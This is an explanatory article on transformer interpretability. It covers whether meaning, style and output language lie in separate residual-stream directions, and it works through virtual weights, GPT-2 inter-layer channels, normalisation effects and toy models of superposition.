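# Separate directions for meaning, style and target language in the transformer residual stream

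## What is the residual stream, and what would it mean for kinds of information to be separate in it?

The residual stream is the vector, or list of numbers, that a transformer keeps for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current large language models. Each layer adds to this vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final sum. One vector therefore has to carry what the text means, how it is phrased, which language it is in and which language the model should write in next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have asked whether these kinds of information lie in separate parts of the stream. If they do, someone could make a model answer in French instead of English without changing the content of the answer.

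### A running sum

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model then looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. All these vectors have the same length, usually written d. Among the seven models in *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), d ranges from 2,048 in the smallest to 5,120 in Qwen 3.5-27B.

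The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets one token's position take in information from earlier positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Each part computes a vector of length d and adds it to what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for a single layer j, here with a for the attention output and b for the MLP output:

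hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + aⱼ + bⱼ

Applied over and over, this turns into a plain sum. For a model with 24 layers and an embedding e, the stream at the end is

h₂₄ = e + a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂ + … + a₂₄ + b₂₄

The model rescales this total and multiplies it by one last matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The model then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

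There is one such stream per token. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the streams to parallel rivers and the added vectors to tributaries; information can move from one stream to another only through attention. The stream itself computes nothing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it and writes to the stream by adding its result. The product of one layer's output weights with another's input weights, called a virtual weight, gives the strength of the direct connection between the two layers.

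After the network has added forty-eight vectors to the embedding, the sum has no labels showing which part concerns French and which concerns formality. A later layer can pick out one part only by its direction.

### Directions, projections and right angles

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), it is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. For two vectors of length one, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways.

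A direction in the residual stream is a vector of length one. The inner product of the stream h with a direction u, written ⟨u, h⟩, measures how far h extends along u and serves as the readout for the property u represents. Multiplying u by this readout gives the projection of h onto u. Subtracting the projection from h leaves a vector with no component along u. This subtraction is called projecting out a direction.

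A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. Two directions that do not lie on one line span a plane, and three that do not lie in one plane span a three-dimensional space. The number of independent directions is the subspace's rank. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is at a right angle to every vector in the other.

We talk about directions rather than individual numbers in the list because the architecture gives those numbers no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Much of the field therefore assumes that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "the text is in French", corresponds to a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

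### Meaning, style and two kinds of language

Suppose that a model has the task of restating a short sentence. Four changes to the task leave everything else alone.

| Sentence the model reads | Language it is to write in | What differs from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed on Sundays. | English | – |
| The shop is closed on Mondays. | English | meaning |
| Shop's shut Sundays. | English | style |
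| Le magasin est fermé le dimanche. | English | input language |
| The shop is closed on Sundays. | French | target language |

Meaning is what a text says, which a good translation or rewording keeps. Style is how the text says it: its formality, tone or brevity. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because people write in their own style about their own subjects. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, trained a classifier to identify who wrote a scientific abstract from its style. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. It was also right for 31.0% of abstracts that a model had written in its own neutral style from outlines of the same papers, so a good part of what looked like style was subject matter.

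The input language is the language of the text the model reads, and the target language is the language it is supposed to write in. Most text continues in the language it began in, so the two usually coincide, and measurements on ordinary text cannot tell them apart. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that language identity stays recoverable in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. That result concerns the input language, so a classifier that detects "French" in a late layer may be picking up the language of the prompt rather than that of the coming answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied two definitions of "the language" to the same internal states. The first compares a state with the typical states for each input language, and its results follow the input. The second turns the state into words and checks which language they belong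 to, and its results lean towards English even where the first gives English little probability.

A model may also interpret a question correctly but reply fluently in the wrong language, a failure that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) and earlier work call language confusion. Studying meaning and output language separately requires prompts in which each can be set independently. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) use such prompts in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each translation prompt specifies an input language, an output language and a concept, for example English, French and CLOUD, and the experimenters can vary any of the three.

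### The simplest hypothesis

Dumas and colleagues also wrote down what independence of concept and language could look like. The vector for a concept in a given language would be the sum of a concept part and a language part, with the first in some subspace and the second in the set of all vectors at right angles to it. Adding style gives the simplest hypothesis for the kinds of information in the table:

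h = m + l + s

Here m represents the meaning, l the target language and s the style. Each lies in its own subspace, orthogonal to the other two. The equation is a simplification because it leaves out the input language, which would need a fourth term, and much else that a real stream contains, such as grammar and position in the sentence.

The equation alone is also nearly trivial, because any three mutually orthogonal subspaces that together span the space split every vector into three parts this way. The hypothesis has content because it requires m to stay the same when the target language switches from English to French, l to stay the same when Sundays become Mondays, and s to stay the same under both changes. If that holds, a readout along a language direction picks up only l, since m and s have an inner product of zero with that direction. Replacing l with the corresponding vector for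 French would then change only the language of the answer.

What happens when the angle is not quite right? Let u be a language direction and v a style direction, with an inner product of 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. Let h hold 2 units of language and 3 of style, so that h = 2u + 3v. The language readout is then

⟨u, h⟩ = 2⟨u, u⟩ + 3⟨u, v⟩ = 2 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6

and not 2. The extra 0.6 is interference: it comes entirely from style, and it would grow to 2 if the text had 10 units of style. The style readout suffers too, at 3.4 where it should be 3.

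A later layer can still recover the true value. If it reads along w = (u − 0.2v)/0.96, it gets exactly 2, because w has an inner product of 1 with u and 0 with v. So overlap between the directions along which a model writes does harm only if later layers read along those same directions without correcting for it. Some overlap is hard to avoid. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates that three mutually perpendicular directions do not fit in a plane. Likewise, a model that represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition) must let some of their directions overlap.

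### Tools for finding and changing a direction

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a text is formal or informal, from the numbers in the stream. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace many findings between 2016 and 2019 to it and related tools. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

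Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to the stream while the model runs. They usually compute it by averaging the model's activations (its internal vectors) over each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Popp and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the average for neutral abstracts written by a model from the average for an author's own abstracts of the same papers, so that the topic would cancel out and mostly style would remain.

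Activation patching means copying an internal vector from one run of a model into another and checking how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The choice of the second prompt, which supplies the vectors, determines what the experiment can find. Patching in vectors from the Italian version of the prompt shows where the model represents the language, and patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark.

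### Three tests of separation

People who call two kinds of information "separate" may have any of three things in mind, and each calls for a different test.

The first question, about geometry, is whether the directions are at right angles. To check, one finds a direction for language and another for style, using probes or differences of averages, and computes their inner product. This describes only the directions, not whether language and style are correlated in actual texts. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that neither orthogonality nor lack of correlation implies the other. If all the French texts in a collection are formal and all the English ones casual, the language and style readouts will rise and fall together even if the directions are exactly at right angles.

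Containment means that removing the subspace also removes the information. To test this for language, one projects out the supposed language subspace and trains a fresh probe on what is left. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average vector. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the property, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests its erased representations with them.

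The outcome also depends on the texts. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Remove the subspace for grammatical number, and the choice of verb still gives the number away completely, although the subspace was the correct one. (Their name for this test is "erasure". They use "containment" for the reverse demand, that the subspace hold nothing except the concept.)

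Kinds of information are causally independent if an intervention can change one without changing the others. To test this, researchers steer or patch the model's activations, then check whether the output is in the intended language and whether its meaning and style are unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a variable that can be used to control behaviour, but that it takes further evidence to show that the model itself uses that variable in its computation.

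Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. Suppose a model encodes "French" along two different directions, both orthogonal to every style direction. These directions pass the geometric test, but projecting out one leaves the other, and a probe finds French as easily as before. Popp and colleagues found something similar with style. The steering vectors they computed by hand were nearly orthogonal to those a trained network predicted, yet both sets reached comparable style accuracy. This is evidence about steering, not a direct test of containment, but it counts against the idea that an author's style lies on one particular axis.

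Containment can hold even when causal independence fails completely. The whole residual stream is a subspace that contains all of the stream's information about language, but overwriting it also erases the meaning. A smaller subspace that holds all of the language information and a little of the meaning has the same problem to a lesser degree.

A right angle between two directions is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for causal independence, although people take this relation for granted more often than any other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the usual view, that two features can change independently only if their directions have an inner product of zero, and cites word vectors in which "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". This is correct for a readout along the same directions, as the 2.6 shows. But a later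 layer that reads along the corrected direction w would detect no change in language when someone adds style along v, so the two can be independent even at an angle of 78 degrees. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.601, yet steering with the first mainly changes nervousness and has a smaller effect on carelessness. Features at right angles can still affect each other because later layers are nonlinear and can mix them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one of two orthogonal directions weakened the other in later layers.

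Being able to control a property by pushing along a direction also doesn't mean that the direction contains all the information about that property. Srivastav could switch the output of Qwen 3.5-2B between Chinese and English by pushing the stream along a single axis, and in the best settings most answers kept their content. But projecting out that same axis in the early and middle layers hardly affected the language. The share of Chinese characters stayed close to its usual 0.89, and it dropped sharply, to 0.176, only when the axis was projected out at the last layer. Much of the information about the target language was evidently outside that axis.

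## How do layers pass messages through a shared sum?

A component reads from the stream by multiplying the stream vector h by a matrix. This takes the inner product of h with each row of the matrix, so a matrix with 128 rows produces 128 numbers. To write, the component multiplies its results by an output matrix, whose columns are vectors in the same space as h, and adds the product to h.

The heads in an attention layer work independently, and each adds its output to the stream. Each head has one pair of matrices (queries and keys) that selects which earlier tokens to take information from. Another pair (values and outputs) determines what the head copies from those tokens and which directions it writes along. Each neuron in an MLP reads along one direction, applies a nonlinear function to the value it reads, and writes the result along another direction.

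Whatever a component adds stays in the sum. If layer 3 adds 2u, the input to layer 30 still contains 2u unless a layer in between adds −2u. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons cancel earlier additions this way. These neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so each one subtracts some of whatever it reads.

Training can make some coordinates of the stream matter more than others, even though the architecture treats them all alike. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deleted the two coordinates with the largest typical values from the 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The model lost 57.5% of its ability to copy repeated text.

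### Virtual weights

Suppose an early component computes a list of numbers z and writes Wz, where W is its output matrix. Let g stand for everything else in the stream. A later component with input matrix R then reads

R(g + Wz) = Rg + (RW)z

The product RW is the virtual weight matrix between the two components. Multiplying z by RW gives the early component's direct contribution to what the later one reads, however many layers lie between them. The early component may also affect the later one indirectly, by changing what the layers in between write, but RW does not include this effect.

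For two neurons, the product is a single number. Suppose a stream has three dimensions and a neuron writes along (2, 0, 1). If a later neuron has input weights (1, 3, −1), the virtual weight between them is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Another later neuron, with input weights (1, 5, −2), has a virtual weight of 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, so it reads nothing that the first neuron writes.

Wang counts about 620 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small that could be connected this way, and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, an openly released research model with 6.9 billion parameters. Many of these connections are probably useless or harmful, since vectors in a crowded space rarely have an inner product of exactly zero.

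### How crowded is the stream?

Consider a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 32 heads per layer, each working with 128 dimensions internally. A head's output matrix has 128 columns, so the head can only write to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. That is about 3% of the stream, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces. But if all 32 heads in a layer did so, they could take up all 4,096 dimensions (32 × 128), leaving none for the token embedding, the MLPs or any other layer. With 32 layers, giving every head a separate subspace could require 131,072 dimensions.

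The MLPs make this worse. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons of 25 layers have already written to the stream, or 100 neurons per dimension, and just as many will read from it afterwards.

Heads may need much less room than they have, at least for choosing which tokens to attend to. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compares how many independent components are needed to explain a given share of the variation in the query-key weights and in the attention scores on real text. In three models with 128-dimensional heads, the weights needed 66 to 75 components and the attention scores only 10 or 11. These figures cover only how heads read from the stream, but even if each head also wrote to just 11 dimensions, 32 heads would use 352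 dimensions per layer, and the stream would run out of dimensions at the twelfth layer. So layers have to share, either by clearing out old information or by letting their directions overlap.

### A channel in GPT-2

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested whether a trained model, GPT-2 small, sends messages between layers through small subspaces. They studied heads whose roles earlier researchers had worked out, using sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". One head detects that "John" has occurred twice. Several "inhibition" heads then reduce a later "mover" head's attention to "John", and the mover head copies "Mary" to the output.

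Merullo and colleagues started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for the strength of a connection:

‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On whole heads the score was close to useless: pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

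W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each piece reads along one direction (v), multiplies the readout by a strength (s) and writes the result along another direction (u). The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces, and one can score each separately against a later head.

Now the connections stood out. In one inhibition head, one piece's connection to the mover head scored five standard deviations above average. The head that detects duplicates connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces.

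High scores only show that a connection is possible, so Merullo and colleagues also intervened. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to "John". Deleting the top-scoring piece from one inhibition head usually cut this difference by 7–14%, although for one of the four heads it made little difference. When they kept only the top-scoring piece of each inhibition head, the measure fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the piece with the largest s, it fell to 0.04, so the direction along which a head writes most strongly was evidently not the one that mattered here.

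They then replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of the single writing direction. Pushing one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and pushing the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The signal therefore means something like "avoid the first name" and carries no information about the name itself. This is a small example of the separation that h = m + l + s assumes, with position represented along one direction and the names elsewhere.

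Patching the channel's contents between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names, but flipped the answer only 35% of the time. A vector that other researchers had optimised directly for this task did somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the gap and flipping the answer 45.1% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues designed a shopping task to test longer lists. A prompt might list a pencil, a cup and an apple to buy, then say that the apple and the pencil come first. The model should continue with the cup. One direction was no longer enough, because scaling it moved the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. With three directions, taken from the inhibition heads, they could also move attention to the objects in between. They tried a grid of points in this three-dimensional space and found that it divides into regions, one for each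 position in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions become small and start to break up.

Setting the three components to a region chosen for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This shows that the subspace controls which item the model retrieves, and it fits the experimenters' explanation that GPT-2 fails on long lists partly because the positions crowd one another. It isn't a way to fix the model, because they had to know the correct answer's position to choose the region.

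It is unclear how far this generalises. Merullo and colleagues found a similar one-piece channel in Pythia-160M, but both it and GPT-2 are tiny models. They relied on years of earlier work on GPT-2. They found no comparable channel for signals that enter a later head through its keys. They also could not compute the scores for query and key connections in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

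### Channels in larger models

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid the problem with rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors first, so that each head again has one fixed query-key matrix. They split that matrix into singular directions and project every earlier component's output onto each direction, treating each combination of component and direction as a candidate signal. Then they remove the most influential candidates one by one until the head stops attending to the token in question.

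On three tasks, including the names task with John and Mary, most of the signals they found used a single direction. Deleting selected signals on the names task often changed the model's performance measurably, even though the stream's cosine similarity with its original value stayed close to 0.99. These results extend the low-rank picture to Gemma-2 2B, Google's model with about two billion parameters, but the signals there were harder to interpret. An automatic procedure found a description that passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

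Franco and colleagues also ran the names task in four languages. The same heads and MLPs took part across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Related languages tended to have more similar circuits. If these signals carried only meaning, the same directions should work for every language. So shared components are weak evidence for a shared, language-independent representation.

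Wang scored every possible connection in seven models, up to Pythia-6.9B. The scores come from the weights alone, so they show which channels could exist, not which ones the model uses on a given text. The baseline is the average squared score for random matrices, 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each trained model were more than two standard deviations from it, many of them *less* aligned than chance. For connections where one head passes on information that another head has moved, 65% of pairs in GPT-2 small were below the baseline and 25% above. Models with random starting weights show hardly any of this deviation, and in the Pythia models it appeared only after the first thousand training steps. Training apparently pushes some components' subspaces apart, as one would expect if crosstalk between them were harmful, although Wang leaves the reason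 open.

In Wang's most striking result, deleting two of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 dimensions at every layer removed 89.5% of its ability to copy a repeated sequence of random tokens, while deleting two random dimensions removed 0.2%. But the deletion also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 5,400. A model in that condition can hardly do anything, so the result is little evidence of a channel specifically for copying. The evidence from GPT-2 small is better, because the same procedure removed 92.3% of copying but raised the loss by only 1.6 nats, which lowers that probability by a factor of five.

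### Every write changes every reading

In most current models, each layer first normalises the stream, a step the equation R(g + Wz) has so far left out. The common version, RMSNorm, divides h by its length, multiplies it by a constant and then scales each coordinate by a learned factor called a gain. Elhage and colleagues set this step aside because everything in it except the division by a varying length can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices.

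That division makes all the parts of the stream depend on one another. If the two directions in the earlier example are exactly at right angles, 2 units of language and 3 units of style give a vector of length √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.6, so the language readout after division is 2/3.6 ≈ 0.55. If the text becomes more formal and the style component rises to 10, the length is about 10.2 and the language readout falls to 0.20. The readout falls even though nothing was written along the language direction and the two directions don't overlap.

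*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) proves that attention heads can read parts of a normalised stream independently only if the parts are at right angles to each other and each has a constant length. A language component could then point in different directions for French and English, but it could not become stronger or weaker.

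This interference weakens the separation, but in practice the effect may well be small. It multiplies all readouts by the same factor, so it preserves their signs and ratios. A real stream also contains much more than two features. If the rest of the vector in the example has length 50 and is at right angles to both directions, raising style from 3 to 10 lowers the language readout by only about 2%. Menary and colleagues tested models trained to do addition. When they changed the lengths of the vectors inside the attention heads by up to about 10%, a head that had focused on one token switched to another in roughly 1% of cases. They also tried normalising after the reading step, which removes the need for right angles and constant lengths. Those models did about as well on familiar problems and worse on unfamiliar ones.

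### The stream grows

The vector also gets longer as it passes through the layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers analysed. A signal that stays unchanged in the sum therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. If the vector grows 4.4 times longer, the signal's readout after normalisation falls to 23% of its original size, unless later layers read it with larger weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this shrinking share "dilution", a term from the developers of the Kimi models.

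Late layers have the opposite problem. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a long vector is harder to change, because an addition of a given size turns it by a smaller angle. This matters because the next layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. A steering vector that changes the output language when added at layer 5 may therefore be too short to do so at layer 25.

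The stream's growth need not be a defect, however. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that the normalisation gains in 16 models change systematically with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same rising curve. Larger gains would offset some of the dilution, though Srivastava and Kanan interpret the pattern as a code for the layer's position. They also trained models in which each layer's gains follow a simple function of its depth. These models learned to read from the stream more weakly and write to it more strongly, which made its variance 4 to 100 times larger at 1.3 billion parameters. They still reached the loss of a standard model of that size with an estimated 3.4 times less computation.

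Some recent models give up the plain sum altogether. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a stream of 7,168 dimensions. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), it groups its layers into eight blocks and lets each layer choose how much to take from each block and from the embedding. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the version without blocks. The input to layer l is

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

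where v₀ is the embedding, the other v's are the earlier layers' outputs and the α's are positive weights that sum to one. In a standard stream every weight is 1. Here the weights depend on the layer that reads and on the outputs themselves, so the virtual weight between two layers becomes αRW and varies from token to token. The directions still mean the same thing, but one can no longer find the strength of a connection from the weight matrices alone.

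### Is the stream linear?

John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, makes a more basic objection. People often justify linear methods such as steering vectors by saying that the residual stream is linear. The stream at layer 20 is linear in the outputs of earlier layers, because it is their sum, but it doesn't respond linearly to a change made at an earlier layer. If someone adds a vector v at layer 10, layers 11 to 20 all receive a different input and respond to it nonlinearly. The stream at layer 20 is still a sum, but the outputs of those ten layers have changed, so the total doesn't change by v or by any simple function of v.

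Hewitt adds that being a sum of layer outputs is a very weak property. A network without residual connections has it too, because the current vector is 1 times the last layer's output plus 0 times all the others. Every layer also begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, but this adds little, since an MLP can then compute almost any function of the result.

I think this is right about interventions, and it means we can't infer from "the layers add" that adding a vector will have a predictable effect. Hewitt's further claim that layers don't write linearly is less general, because his formula for the MLP includes a normalisation of its output. In models that normalise only the input, an MLP writes exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' output directions.

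Parts of the channel picture still hold. For any single run of a model, we can split a readout exactly into the contributions of the components that wrote to the stream, because normalisation divides all of them by the same number. Franco and colleagues' method depends on this. A head that reads 128 dimensions is also unaffected by the other 3,968, except through their effect on the vector's length. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in practice, perhaps because residual connections make it easy for training to find solutions that use addition. He asks only that researchers judge such methods by their results.

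Having separate directions for language, style and meaning gives the least protection against interference in the MLPs. An MLP with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions can usually read every direction, so it can't keep language away from style by ignoring one of them. A push towards French at layer 10 enters every later MLP, and any of them may respond by writing along a direction for formality or meaning, even if the original push was at right angles to both. Whether they do depends on the trained weights.

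## Why do features overlap, and when should groups of them keep apart?

When a model represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), the pattern of which features occur together in the training text largely determines which directions overlap and how much harm the overlap does. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data. The experimenters choose the features, so they can check how the network represents each one.

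### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained the model that most later work builds on. Its input x lists the strengths of n features. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses this list into a shorter vector h with d entries and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

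x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is wᵢ, the direction for feature i, so h is a weighted sum of feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each of those directions. The list b holds a constant for each feature, called its bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to shrink the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important.

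With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model keeps depends on how sparse they are. If they are nearly always active, the model gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model keeps only the two most important features at any sparsity, one per dimension.

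The value that the ReLU receives for feature i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. A feature with strength zero adds nothing to the sum, so only the other *active* features interfere. The extra 0.6 in the earlier example with language and style was a sum of this kind with a single term.

The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Its five directions, numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, each have length one. Neighbours have an inner product of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones, so only feature 1 is left. The bias also lowers feature 1's readout to 0.69, which the model can partly make up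 for with longer vectors.

If features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points exactly along direction 2. After the bias and the ReLU, the outputs for features 1 and 3 are zero and the output for feature 2 is 0.31, so the output contains only a feature that was absent from the input. This kind of error requires two active features. If each feature is active independently with probability p, both features in a given pair are active with probability p², which falls much faster than p as features become sparser. For sparse features, the benefit of representing another feature can therefore outweigh the occasional error.

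Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. The model left some features out when h was short, and represented all of them once h exceeded a critical width. This width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number. When some features occurred more often than others, the frequent ones took up more of the space.

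### How strong is the interference?

For random directions, the typical inner product follows from a short argument. Take a direction u and rotate the space so that u becomes the first axis. The inner product of u with a random direction v is then just the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The inner product therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. (Two whole subspaces overlap more than this by chance.)

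Suppose that 100 other features are active, each with strength 1. Each adds about 0.016 to the readout, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. Random signs partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of terms:

√100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16

When the noise is 0.16, a feature with strength 1 is easy to tell from zero. With 1,000 other active features, the noise would be 0.49 and many readouts would be wrong. Guo and colleagues use the same rule in their theory, where the variance of the noise is the number of active features times their average squared strength times the average squared overlap. The average squared overlap approaches 1/d when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

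The stream can hold a huge number of features if few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected number of pairs with an inner product above 0.1 in absolute value is less than one.

Could a model do much better than random? On average it can't. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, review a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n directions in d dimensions. Averaged over pairs, it comes to

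(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For 100,000 features and 4,096 dimensions, the square root of this is 0.0153, and random directions give 0.0156.

But the overlap need not be spread evenly across pairs. Suppose a model splits the 100,000 features into two equal groups and gives each group 2,048 dimensions of its own. Inner products between the groups are then exactly zero. Within a group, their typical size rises to about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, and the average square over all pairs does not change. This helps if features from different groups often occur together and features from the same group seldom do.

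### The decoder matters

Whether an overlap is harmful also depends on how later layers read the stream. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The features x₁ and x₂ are each independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, and the model stores them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
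|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU decoder, in the last two columns, is wrong only in the last row. If p is 0.05, that row occurs once in 400 inputs, and the decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance. This share approaches 100% as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder explains exactly 50% however rare they are, because half of the variance in h always comes from the other feature.

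A linear probe could do poorly on a feature that a nonlinear MLP neuron detects almost perfectly, so a low probe score is weak evidence that the information is missing.

A linear reader can also correct for overlap, as the direction w did in the earlier example, where the space had room for both features. When features outnumber dimensions, no linear correction works for all of them at once. If the pentagon's five features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, reading each along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the error of 5 from guessing the average every time. The best set of corrected directions reduces the error to 3, the number of features minus the number of dimensions.

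Nonlinear decoders have limits too. If three features have directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, a ReLU decoder can exactly recover any feature that is active alone. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

### Features that exclude one another

In the standard toy model, features are active independently, but Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with correlated features. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, the model placed them close together, and with even less, it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

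*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) extends this argument to groups of features, suggesting that mutual exclusivity may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. If only one feature in a group can be active at a time, the others have strength zero and cannot disturb its readout, so the group can share a few dimensions with little interference. Features from different groups do occur together, so overlap between groups would often cause errors. The ideal arrangement is therefore to give each group its own subspace, in which its features overlap heavily, and to keep the subspaces at right angles to each other.

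Exclusive groups are common in language. If the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it cannot be Bob. Such a group works like a variable in a program, which holds one value at a time.

Huang and Hahn tested the argument on 40 features in two groups of 20, compressed into 12 dimensions. For each input, a group had a 25% chance of being inactive. Otherwise, exactly one of its features was active, so both groups were active on 56% of inputs. After training, features from different groups had inner products of zero, while features in the same group overlapped. Each group took up just five dimensions, and the model left only 5.9% of the variance in its input unexplained.

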